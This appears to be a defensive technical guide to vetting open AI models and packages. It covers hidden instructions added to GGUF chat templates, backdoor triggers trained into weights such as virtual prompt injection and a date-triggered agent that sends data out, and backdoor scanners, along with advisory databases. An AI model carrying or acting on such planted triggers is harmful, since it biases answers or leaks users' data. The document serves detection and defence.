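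Hugging Face may scan templates for program code, since it uses a scanner from JFrog, which describes GGUF templates that run Python code as a threat. That description doesn't cover templates that only add text. Hugging Face's newest security service, Nightwatch, addresses a different problem. Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA* describes it as a paid service that watches a company's accounts for suspicious activity, such as the use of a stolen access token.

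A model page without a warning therefore says almost nothing about the template.

### How to read a scanner's alarm

Malicious templates are so rare that even an accurate scanner can raise mostly false alarms. Düzgün found five malicious models among 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, or 1 in 45,262. Suppose a scanner catches all five and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless repositories. It would raise about 226 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be for malicious models.

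A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. The best pickle scanner in Qin and colleagues' test flagged 0.7% of harmless models. At that rate, a template scanner would raise nearly 1,600 false alarms.

Knowing more about a model changes the odds that an alarm is right. All five malicious models had names that advertised them as uncensored or "abliterated", another term for a model with its refusals removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models on the site had such labels in July. If only those models were scanned, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce six or seven false alarms alongside the five true ones, so more than 40% of alarms would be right.

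This second calculation is rough because the July count includes models in other formats, and because it is easy to pick the right group after seeing which models were malicious. Even in this group, the rate is less than 1 in 1,000, so the result doesn't mean that uncensored models are usually malicious.

Both calculations use five as the true total, although Düzgün's scanner may have missed some. Someone should read each flagged template. Reading one takes minutes, and many repositories share the same template, so a hub or a large company could group identical templates and read one from each group.

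### Checking one file

As with any model, the reviewer starts from the original maker's website. If the maker offers its own GGUF version, the organisation should use it. Otherwise, the reviewer has to check a file that a third party converted.

#### Extracting the template

A GGUF file stores its template under the name "tokenizer.chat_template", and free tools can print it without running the model. The reviewer needs to extract it from the exact file the organisation will use, because a repository often offers the same model at several levels of precision, each in its own file. In 2025 Fogel found that Hugging Face's page showed the template from only the first file, so a clean template on the page did not mean the templates in the other files were clean.

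One file may hold several chat templates, so the reviewer should extract them all. Hodgkinson looked for every entry whose name began with "tokenizer.chat_template" and found separate templates for tool use.

Models in safetensors format need the same check, although their templates are easier to find. They are usually in a separate file named "chat_template.jinja" or in "tokenizer_config.json".

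#### Comparing it with the original publisher's

Next, the reviewer compares the extracted template with the one in the original maker's repository. This is the most reliable way to find a small addition to a long template. Fogel and colleagues published a tool for this comparison, and an organisation can run the comparison automatically before it deploys any model.

The comparison should use a program that checks the raw text character by character. Elliott warns that some characters are invisible on screen but readable by a model, so two templates can look identical even if one contains a hidden sentence.

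Differences between templates can be harmless. Converters change templates to suit particular software, and some organisations add their own safety rules. Models that use tools or process images often need custom templates, so an unfamiliar template is less surprising in these models, but malicious instructions are also easier to hide there. Rejecting every model whose template differs would exclude many harmless models. The comparison is meant to narrow hundreds of lines to the few that someone needs to read.

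A modified model, such as an uncensored one, may have no official template to compare against. In that case, the reviewer can compare its template with that of the model it was based on. If no trustworthy original exists, the reviewer needs to read the whole template.

#### Reading each added condition

Ordinary conditions in a template check who sent a message, whether tools are available, or whether the operator has supplied a system prompt. For example, a template might add a harmless default such as "You are a helpful assistant" when the operator has supplied none.

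A condition that depends on the words of a user's message needs a good explanation. For example, a template might check for the word "refund" and then add a sentence about where to send the customer. This has nothing to do with formatting, so the model should not be used until someone can explain it. Fogel and colleagues suggest looking for three features together: a loop through the messages, a comparison of the user's words with a particular phrase, and a new system instruction after that comparison. Each feature has legitimate uses, but the combination is unusual.

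The reviewer also needs to read sentences that the template adds without any condition. Mir2k's template added its instruction to every conversation, so a search for triggers alone could have missed it. Other warning signs are:

- a web address, a command or the name of a tool in the added text
- a direction to hide something from the user
- text in an encoded form that a person can't read
- a condition that depends on the date
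- any step that deletes or rewords a message.

If a condition remains unclear, the reviewer can run the template on two short conversations, one with the suspicious phrase and one without, and compare the results. This works because a template always produces the same text from the same input. The test doesn't require the model, but the reviewer should run it on an isolated machine in case the template contains code.

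Chatting with the model is a poor substitute, because even thousands of normal answers may never include the trigger.

#### Looking for data after the last tensor

The list of tensors at the start of a GGUF file shows where the model's data should end, and the reviewer compares that position with the size of the file. For example, if the data begins at byte 8,000,000 and the last tensor ends 5,000,000,000 bytes later, the file should be about 5,008,000,000 bytes long. A file of 5,020,000,000 bytes has about 12 million bytes that the model doesn't use, which is roughly the space ollie and its padding took up in Mir2k's first model. A few extra bytes may be ordinary padding, but the reviewer needs to find out why a file has several extra megabytes.

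An antivirus scan can't replace this check. In Mir2k's second model, ollie was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. The software that loads safetensors files, by contrast, rejects any file with unexplained data at the end.

Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, checks both the template and the end of the file. It can also make a clean copy with the same weights. 黃 reports that it can examine a file on Hugging Face from its web address, so users don't have to download several gigabytes. The tool is new, and KIberblick had not tested it but recommends reading its code and running it in isolation. KIberblick also warns that a clean result doesn't make an unknown publisher trustworthy.

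The template and the end of the file need separate checks because either can be clean when the other is not. Reading the template would have exposed timdedid's models, which had nothing attached to the end of the file. Only the file's length would have revealed the attack in a Mir2k model downloaded on 25 November.

#### Supplying a reviewed template

Some software lets the operator supply a template from a separate file instead of using the one in the model. ThreatRoundup recommends this for teams. The operator reads the original maker's template, saves it, and uses it for every copy of the model, so any instruction in the downloaded file's template has no effect. The operator should confirm that the software uses the saved template, and should still reject a model with a program attached to the end.

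#### Repeating the check at each update

Approval covers one pinned version, as for other model files. Any new version needs the full check again, even if its page says only the template has changed. Mir2k's templates changed within four days of the first upload, while the weights stayed the same.

If an organisation learns of a new hiding place, such as the space after the last tensor, it should recheck the files it has already approved.

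## Testing model weights for trained-in triggers

Training can make a model behave as if someone had added a hidden instruction to its prompt. Unlike an altered chat template, which adds instructions as text and leaves the weights unchanged, a trained-in trigger is part of the weights and gives a reviewer no text to find. The reviewer has to test the model itself, and the available tests are much less reliable than reading a template.

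### How training replaces a hidden instruction

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) named this attack "virtual prompt injection" in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. The attacker chooses a trigger scenario, such as questions about Joe Biden, and a "virtual prompt", such as an instruction to describe him negatively. When a user asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan, the model answers as if the user had added that instruction.

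When a request fits the scenario, the model answers as if the virtual prompt came right after it. It answers all other requests as written. The virtual prompt is never added to the text, so a complete log of what the model read would look normal.

The researchers planted this behaviour through the examples that teach a model to follow instructions:

1. They collected requests that fit the scenario.
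2. They had another model answer each request with the virtual prompt attached.
3. They removed the virtual prompt and kept the original request with the slanted answer.
4. They mixed these pairs into the ordinary training examples.

Adding 52 such pairs, 0.1% of the training data, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%. With 520 pairs, the share reached 44.5%. Openly adding a similar instruction to an untampered model's prompt produced a share of only 11%. The same number of pairs raised the share of negative answers from 6% to 72% for OpenAI, but only from 10% to 32% for abortion. The quality of the model's answers to general requests hardly changed.

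Yan and colleagues used Alpaca 7B, an early and fairly small model. More recent work has studied harmful actions instead of slanted opinions. *SilentCall* (2026) trained an agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy had a 2026 date in its settings and an extra tool call that sent data out.

The person who uploads a model may not know it has a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who can only add a small amount of text to the public internet data used for pretraining, and who doesn't know how developers will train the model afterwards. The backdoors could survive harmless later training, and they worked more often in larger models.

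### Why checking the files is not enough

File scans and template comparisons can't reveal a trained-in trigger, because it exists only as a pattern in the weights.

If a model's checksum matches the original maker's release, no later uploader has changed the weights, but the maker, or someone who poisoned the maker's training data, could still have planted a trigger. Fine-tuning (training a model further for a particular purpose) changes the checksum whether or not it adds a trigger.

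Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites experiments at the AI company Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove one. One kind, which trained the model on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoor harder to detect.

### Four ways to look for a trigger

#### Searching for inputs that change behaviour

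The most direct test is to try many inputs and look for one that sharply changes the model's answers. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. With a vocabulary that size, a five-token trigger could be any of more than 10<sup>22</sup> sequences, so a search needs some way to reduce the number of candidates.

*CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that three earlier search methods recovered a one-token trigger for some combinations of model, dataset and amount of poisoning, but not for others. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that, in tests on six models with planted backdoors, searching a model's vocabulary turned up many strings that made it misbehave but were unrelated to the planted trigger. Finding such a string therefore does not prove that someone planted it.

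Testers can look for triggers without access to the weights by feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), this method found triggers in 23 of 1,067 rounds with backdoored models and raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds with clean ones. The low rate per round matters less if a tester can run hundreds of rounds, but 200 rounds with one backdoored model found no trigger.

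Triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are harder to find than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

#### Looking for memorised training text

Language models memorise some of their training text, and a backdoored model may have memorised the examples that taught it the backdoor. A tester can start, as Microsoft's scanner does, by prompting the model to produce such text and looking for phrases that keep recurring.

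#### Reading internal activations

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt, to separate prompts with a trigger from prompts without one. The separation was almost perfect in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers already knew the triggers.

Someone checking a stranger's model doesn't know the trigger, and the activations may look normal until it appears in the prompt. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention, the part of a model's computation that determines how strongly each token affects the others, was abnormal in the backdoored models studied only when the prompt contained the trigger. Reading activations is therefore more useful for assessing a suspected trigger than for clearing a model when no trigger is suspected.

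#### Comparing a model with a clean one

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026) compare a suspect model with one they assume is clean. They train the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's, then give both models a wider set of prompts. The models should still differ on prompts close to the trigger, because the clean model has never learned the hidden behaviour.

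The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of this difference. They scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means that all the groups related to the backdoor came first. For eight backdoors, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The method worked for triggers based on meaning as well as for fixed strings. It has no simple false-alarm rate because it produces a list of topics to investigate rather than deciding whether a model has a backdoor. The researchers chose a few of the prompt groups because they were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but a defender's collection might not.

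*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for examining the weights of fine-tuned models without running them. The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It failed on both backdoors trained with a penalty designed to defeat it, although those backdoors still worked every time. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar countermeasure against their own method and found that it also weakened the backdoor, but attackers might find a better one.

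### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft for open-weight models. The tester needs the model files and hardware that can run them, but doesn't have to train anything or know the trigger in advance. The scanner can't check a model that is available only through an online service, because it has to read the model's attention and next-token probabilities.

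1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the opening of a conversation, up to the point where a user's message would start. The model continues from there, often with text from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings to get varied results.
2. **Find recurring phrases.** It groups similar outputs and keeps strings that appear in at least a third of a group. The largest group supplies the material for the next step.
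3. **Rank possible triggers.** It cuts those strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious sequences.
4. **Test the candidates.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes a large enough difference, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

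The ranking in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays unusually little attention to it, the model becomes more certain of its next words, and the answer it would normally have given becomes unlikely. For a candidate x, the score is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ × attention + δ × uncertainty + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer],

where γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each sign. A low score is suspicious.

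The test in step 4 depends on the kind of harm. For a backdoor that always gives the same reply, the scanner sends the model 24 unrelated questions and checks whether the answers become nearly identical. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, it checks whether the candidate trigger at least doubles the rate of security flaws. The scanner can therefore find a trigger even if the harmful behaviour isn't known in advance, but it needs a suitable test for that type of behaviour. The researchers also weighted the three signs differently in the two cases.

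Testers can activate a backdoor without recovering its exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could activate backdoors.

### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

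| Backdoor | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hostile reply | gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed hostile reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed hostile reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed hostile reply | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed hostile reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed hostile reply | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
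| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code. All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger and the same reply, so the 88% measures how well the scanner works across different models and training methods, but not across different backdoors.

The scanner missed five fixed-reply models. In three, it picked out fragments of the hostile reply instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger did not appear in the list of recurring phrases.

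The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (95% confidence). The result also covers only the fixed-reply test. According to *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), an early version of another scanner reacted to a harmless tutorial on encoding data, and later tests still labelled some clean models "suspicious".

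Microsoft says its scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response. It may miss triggers that developers insert as a "fingerprint" to identify their models, and the researchers haven't tested it on models that process images. They also warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only resemble its trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context. Virtual Prompt Injection would be hard for the scanner to detect because its trigger can be a topic and its answers vary.

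The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoor they had trained. Among the eight backdoors they ranked, their own method scored lowest, at 0.40, on a model with the same trigger as Microsoft's 41 models. The two approaches may therefore catch different backdoors, and a reviewer with enough time could use both.

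### Whether anyone has found one in a public model

There appears to be no documented case of an attacker training a trigger into a publicly distributed model. Hugging Face does host backdoored weights that researchers made for study, including the two that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded, and at least one has "backdoor" in its name.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviewed evidence published up to 5 August 2026 and separated laboratory demonstrations from real incidents. It found no public case of the full attack it examined, in which a dormant instruction spreads to many agents and a later message makes them cause damage. That attack is broader than a trigger in one model's weights, so the finding is some evidence that there are no known real incidents involving such triggers, but it doesn't settle the question.

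The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it is for chat templates. One search covered the templates in every public GGUF repository on Hugging Face, but nobody appears to have published a comparable search of weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner to work at that scale, but their paper includes only 60 models.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek models for censorship of sensitive political topics. A model that answers differently on certain topics may be following its maker's content policy, so the difference alone isn't evidence of a backdoor. Matsuoka adds that a model's country of origin isn't evidence of one either.

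### What a clean test result means

Suppose a shop tests its assistant on 3,000 randomly chosen customer messages, and none gets a harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers were r, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − r)<sup>3,000</sup>, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.1%. The shop can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar messages would get a harmful answer. If it receives 20,000 messages a month, up to 20 harmful answers a month would still be consistent with the test.

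The calculation assumes that the messages are independent. Asking 30 questions 100 times each also gives 3,000 answers, but it tests only 30 inputs.

The result doesn't show how the model responds to a trigger that nobody tried. If a trigger appears in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary messages and always works, a test of 3,000 such messages would miss it about 97% of the time. Its rarity doesn't protect the shop, because an attacker who knows the trigger can send it at any time.

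In Microsoft's study, 35 of the 41 models with the fixed hostile reply never gave it on the 57 test prompts without the trigger. With the trigger, every model gave it at least 80% of the time.

Testers are more likely to find a trigger if they vary the conditions an attacker might use. Matsuoka lists dates, organisations, languages, tool names, text from web pages and events spread over several messages. The agent in *SilentCall* could pass any number of tests that used only dates outside 2026. Each new condition needs its own trials, and the tests should use the complete application, because a model may never receive a tool name or a retrieved page in a plain chat window.

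No set of tests can cover every possible trigger, so the application also needs limits that don't depend on finding the trigger. *SilentCall* proposes checks on the agent while it runs, which don't require access to the weights or training data. Matsuoka notes that a model on a machine with no network connection can't send data to an attacker, whatever its weights contain. The model could still give biased answers or write insecure code.

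## Looking a component up in vulnerability databases and model-hub reports

Before testing a component, a reviewer can check whether someone has already reported it. Several public databases list malicious packages by name and version. No comparable database appears to exist for malicious models, so a reviewer checking a model depends on the hub's warnings and on posts by security companies.

### What each database records

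#### CVE and the National Vulnerability Database

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an international programme that gives each publicly known flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2025-68664. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers, and many of these organisations cover only flaws in their own products.

CVE-2025-68664 is a flaw in how LangChain saves and reloads data, and it could expose secrets. The full record, reproduced in GCVE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), lists the affected product as "langchain" but links to fixed releases of langchain-core. A reviewer who searches CVE records for the exact name of an installed package could therefore miss a flaw that affects it.

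The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists every CVE and traditionally added a severity score and a list of affected products to each. Since 15 April 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, no longer adds these to every entry, because submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), NIST now gives priority to flaws attackers are known to have used, flaws that affect US federal systems, and flaws in software the government classes as critical.

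A Python library used mainly by private companies may fit none of these groups. If the NVD entry for a flaw in such a library has no analysis from NIST, NIST probably hasn't examined the flaw, so the missing analysis doesn't mean the flaw is minor.

#### GitHub's advisories

Entries in the GitHub Advisory Database have identifiers that begin with GHSA. GitHub staff review some advisories and match each one to a package in a public registry, which makes them easier to search by package name than CVE records. Other entries come straight from the NVD without review. Dependabot, GitHub's service for warning developers about the packages their projects use, does not send alerts for these entries.

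GitHub's malware advisories covered only npm until 2026. On 28 July, GitHub announced in *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) that its database now imports reports of malicious packages on PyPI and other registries from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, so older guides that describe the advisories as npm-only are out of date. Developers still have to turn on malware alerts in their settings, so a project that has used Dependabot for years may never have received one.

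GitHub publishes these imported reports without staff review. In GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*, the engineer who leads the Dependabot team explains that a review queue lasting days would help attackers. To guard against false reports, the import stops if a batch is unusually large, and staff investigate. This limit could also delay genuine warnings during a mass attack.

#### PYSEC, MAL and OSV

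The Python Packaging Advisory Database uses the prefix PYSEC for advisories about both malicious packages and accidental vulnerabilities, so the prefix doesn't show which kind of problem an advisory describes. For LiteLLM, PYSEC-2026-2 concerns the malicious releases of March 2026, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) describes an accidental flaw that let ordinary users change the proxy's settings.

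Identifiers that begin with MAL come from OpenSSF's malicious-packages collection, which lists only packages reported as malicious. It opened in 2023 with more than 15,000 reports, and volunteers and automated scanners add to it. Reports are sometimes wrong, so the collection has a separate folder for withdrawn ones.

OSV, a public database run by Google, collects records from the GHSA, PYSEC and MAL series. One search by package name returns the matching records from all three, and an "aliases" field links records about the same problem. This makes OSV the best place to start when looking up a package.

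| Series or database | What it covers | Does it include malicious packages? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | Flaws in named products | Only genuine products that someone altered, and only if the assigning organisation chooses to |
| NVD | Every CVE, with NIST's analysis of priority entries | As for CVE |
| GHSA | Flaws matched to packages, and malware | Yes, in eight package registries |
| PYSEC | Problems in Python packages | Yes, alongside ordinary flaws |
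| MAL | Packages reported as malicious | Yes, and nothing else |
| OSV | Records from GHSA, PYSEC, MAL and other series | Yes |

Two databases may agree only because one copied the other. GitHub found that more than half of the new npm reports reaching OpenSSF each month began as its own advisories. The reviewer needs to check who contributed to each record to find out whether anyone confirmed the report.

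### CVE's rule on deliberately malicious code

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to cause harm. Rule 4.1.7 forbids treating "general purpose deliberately malicious code" as a vulnerability. Rule 4.1.8 allows an exception for products modified to be malicious, such as by adding a backdoor.

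A credential stealer published under a new name should therefore have no CVE. The hijacked releases of LiteLLM and agent-framework could have one, but the rule uses the word "may", so the assigning organisation can decline. When GitHub first published malware advisories, it described malware as ineligible for the CVE process. Under the current rules, that is still true of most malicious packages, but not all.

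Searching only CVE or the NVD is therefore a poor test for malware. CVE also omits some ordinary flaws. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told federal agencies in August that CVE is not a comprehensive list and that they should also fix problems missing from it.

### Reading MAL-2026-5318

MAL-2026-5318 is the record for langchain-core-mcp, the credential stealer presented as part of LangChain. It is more detailed than many MAL records, some of which list no usable version number, but most of its fields can mislead a hurried reader.

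#### Dates and aliases

The record gives its publication time as 6 June 2026 at 06:13 UTC. That time comes from the first contributor's report, which OpenSSF did not import until 8 June, according to the data behind the OSV page. Someone who searched on 7 June would probably have found nothing, even though the record now appears to have existed by then. An auditor checking whether a colleague could have seen a warning needs the import time.

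A copy of the OSV record from 11 June has no alias, but the 7 July version links to PYSEC-2026-1070. Sites that republish these records may show an old version, so the reviewer should check the record at its source.

#### Versions

The affected versions are 1.4.2 and 1.4.3. A scanner compares this list with the versions in a project, so it would not flag any other version of the package. If the whole package is an imitation, the scanner would miss other versions that are also untrustworthy.

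#### Sources

Amazon's scanning service and Kamil Mańkowski, who reports as kam193, contributed the technical description. The record lists Amazon as the "finder" and Mańkowski as the "analyst", but Mańkowski's report is dated five days before Amazon's, so these credits don't establish who found the package first.

Their accounts agree on how the package worked, which is good evidence that it was malicious. The record also links to posts by the security companies Socket and O3 Security, which may offer further confirmation.

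#### File hashes

The record contains SHA-256 hashes for three files: the installable package for version 1.4.3, one of the startup hooks and the package's description file. A reviewer can calculate a downloaded file's hash and compare it with these, even if someone has renamed the file. The record has no hash for the version 1.4.2 package file or for the large JavaScript file that carried out the theft.

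Other long strings in the record look like file hashes but seem to identify the contributors' reports. Mańkowski's three entries list the same two versions with three different strings, which couldn't happen if each string identified a package file. A malicious download wouldn't match any of these strings, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that it was clean.

#### Weakness class

CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a numbered list of types of weakness. The record uses CWE-506, "Embedded Malicious Code", whereas the LangChain flaw CVE-2025-68664 has CWE-502, which covers software that rebuilds objects from untrusted data. The CWE number is a quick way to separate malicious packages from vulnerable ones, but many malware records lack one, and CWE-506 covers everything from a harmless-looking test to a credential stealer.

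The record has no "fixed" version. GitHub says its malware advisories never include one because the only safe course is to stop using the package. That advice suits an imitation package better than a hijacked legitimate one, which may have clean releases from before and after the attack.

#### Impersonation or compromise

Amazon's report describes langchain-core-mcp as an impersonation of LangChain's package, while Mańkowski's describes both versions as "compromised". The difference affects several decisions:

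- If the package was an imitation, no version is safe. If someone hijacked an honest package, earlier versions may be clean.
- A hijacked package has an owner whose account or release system needs securing, and whose other packages need checking. An imitation has no honest owner to warn.
- The CVE rules would allow an identifier for a hijacked package but probably not for an imitation.

The record shows no sign in either case that an attacker had accessed LangChain's own accounts, so users of the real langchain-core don't need to replace it.

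The copied description and repository link suggest that the package is an imitation. The OSV page tags it "compromised-package", but under the heading "Reasons (based on the campaign)", so the tag may describe the wider campaign more than this package. A campaign can include both hijacked packages and imitations. The record doesn't show which this one is, so the safest response is to avoid every version.

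### Records that need a different reading

#### langraph: a probable security test

The package langraph is one letter short of LangGraph. OSV's *MAL-2024-12375* (2026) is titled "Malicious code in langraph (PyPI)", the same wording as for langchain-core-mcp. But Mańkowski, the record's only contributor, classed langraph as PROBABLY_PENTEST, a probable security test, like the misspelled lanchain-openai. Installing or importing langraph sent out basic details, such as the computer's address or username.

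The category appears only in the record's free text, so a scanner that reads just the identifier, package name and version would raise the same alert for langraph and langchain-core-mcp. Someone has to read the record before deciding whether to remove one package or treat the computer as fully compromised.

The record has "2024" in its identifier but a publication date of 14 February 2026, so counting MAL identifiers by year would be a poor way to measure when attacks happened.

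#### PYSEC-2026-2: a genuine package with malicious releases

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) covers LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. It names Callum McMahon of FutureSearch as the reporter and Mike Fiedler, who works on security at PyPI, as the coordinator. Mańkowski is again the analyst. The record attributes the attack to a stolen publishing token and advises anyone who ran LiteLLM to replace every credential it could reach. Because LiteLLM is a real project, its users can return to a clean version.

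According to the record, the malicious code runs when any module from the package is imported, but the code in version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started. Someone with 1.82.8 installed who relied on the record could wrongly conclude that their computer was safe because no program had imported LiteLLM.

OSV's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) covers the same releases in nearly the same words. GitHub filed it as a reviewed advisory, so Dependabot could warn users through ordinary alerts before its malware alerts covered Python.

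| | MAL-2026-5318 | MAL-2024-12375 | PYSEC-2026-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | langchain-core-mcp | langraph | LiteLLM |
| Versions | 1.4.2, 1.4.3 | 0.0.0, 1.0.0 | 1.82.7, 1.82.8 |
| Kind of case | Credential stealer, probably an imitation | Probable security test | Genuine package with malicious releases |
| Named analyst | Mańkowski | Mańkowski | Mańkowski |
| Others involved | Amazon | None | FutureSearch, PyPI |
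| Hash of an installable file | Version 1.4.3 only | None | None |

#### One number for two LiteLLM attacks

LiteLLM also has a MAL record, OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026). In March it covered only that month's two releases and listed PYSEC-2026-2 as its only alias. By 29 October, according to OSV, it also covered version 1.107.0, which attackers had released by a different route seven months after the first two. An organisation that closed its MAL-2026-2144 ticket in April could therefore overlook an October infection. Organisations should record the affected version and the date of the check along with the identifier.

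The October edition also contradicts itself. Its main text describes a credential stealer in 1.107.0 and gives hashes for the three files that contained it. Below that, the section from Amazon's scanner reports no credential theft and no suspicious startup hooks in the same version. LiteLLM and several security companies confirmed that the release was malicious, so Amazon's section is wrong about it. The record doesn't explain the error. Reviewers should read every contributor's section, because any one of them may be wrong.

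### Why a flaw in template handling has a CVE and a poisoned template does not

CVE-2024-34359 is a vulnerability in llama-cpp-python, a library that runs GGUF models from Python programs. Versions before 0.2.72 ran a model's chat template without restricting what its code could do, so a malicious template could take control of the computer. Fogel and colleagues explain that the developers could fix this by running templates in a restricted environment.

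CVE was designed for this kind of problem, where a named product has a weakness, a list of affected versions and a release that fixes the weakness. The upgrade protects users against every template that tries to run code this way.

A template that only adds a hidden instruction does not exploit a flaw in the library, so a CVE for the library would not cover it. The harm comes from one uploaded file, and the remedy is to stop using it.

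The file itself could arguably qualify for an identifier under the exception for products modified to become malicious, and the rules forbid refusing one solely because the product is AI. But the organisation responsible for the product normally gets the first chance to assign an identifier, and when a stranger alters a copy of a model, the supplier of that copy is the attacker. The original maker can reasonably reply that its own release is clean.

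Researchers' demonstration models probably fall outside CVE for another reason, because the rules exclude flaws that someone introduced deliberately for education or research.

GitHub's malware advisories cover eight package registries and no model hubs. None of the malicious Hugging Face models described earlier appears to have a CVE or MAL identifier. Two companies may therefore describe the same model under different names, and a reviewer can't subscribe to alerts for it as they could for a package.

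### What a model hub offers instead

#### Labels and warnings

Hugging Face runs four kinds of scan on uploaded models, according to Fogel and colleagues. One looks for known malware, another for unsafe pickle files, and scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog look for other dangerous content. Hugging Face shows the results on the model's page.

A clean label means that a completed scan found none of the problems it checks for. The label doesn't cover triggers trained into the weights or instructions in a chat template, so the altered models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded passed the scans. The researchers see this as a gap in the whole system rather than a fault in any one scanner.

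Some files have no scan result, so the reviewer should check that each file the organisation will load has a completed one. The reviewer should also interpret warnings carefully, because harmless pickle files often receive them.

#### Disabled repositories

Hugging Face disables a repository when it accepts that the contents are malicious. Disabling a repository is stronger evidence than a scanner's warning, because the hub has acted on a report. But hubs can also remove models for other reasons, such as copyright complaints, and publishers can delete their own work, so a missing page doesn't show why the model is gone.

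The removal also makes later checks harder, because a company that used the model can no longer compare its copy with the hub's and may not be able to see which files the page offered on a given day. Organisations should therefore record the repository's full name, the commit identifier and the hash of each file when they first approve a model.

If an approved model stops downloading, someone should find out why before switching to another source. An automated system that falls back to a mirror could restore the file that the hub had removed.

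#### Vendors' posts

The most detailed information about malicious models usually comes from posts by security companies. These may name the account and repository, give file hashes and describe what the payload did. Because the companies sell malware detection, readers have reason to look for signs of confirmation, such as a takedown by the hub, a second company's analysis or a published hash that others can check.

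Posts are harder to search than a database. A search for a model's short name may bring up hundreds of unrelated results, and an account can reappear under a new name, as one did within five hours in November 2026. Searching for the account name and the exact file hash gives better results.

#### Copies and mirrors after a takedown

A takedown removes a model only from the site that carries it out. Copies remain on the computers of people who downloaded it, in companies' internal stores and in container images built earlier. Other sites may still offer the file, as Ollama's public library did with a copy of timdedid's model.

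A company can search its own storage for the file's hash, which finds exact duplicates, even renamed ones. The search misses versions that someone has converted or saved at another precision, because any change to a file's contents changes its hash, even if the malicious template remains. To find those versions, the company has to extract the template and compare it directly.

Internal mirrors may also keep serving a package that PyPI has removed, but its name and version stay the same, so the OSV record still matches it.

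### MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Its techniques include supply-chain compromise and unsafe model files, which it illustrates with case studies such as the 2022 attack on a package that PyTorch's test releases depended on. A security team can use it to describe an incident in standard terms or to check whether its plans cover a type of attack.

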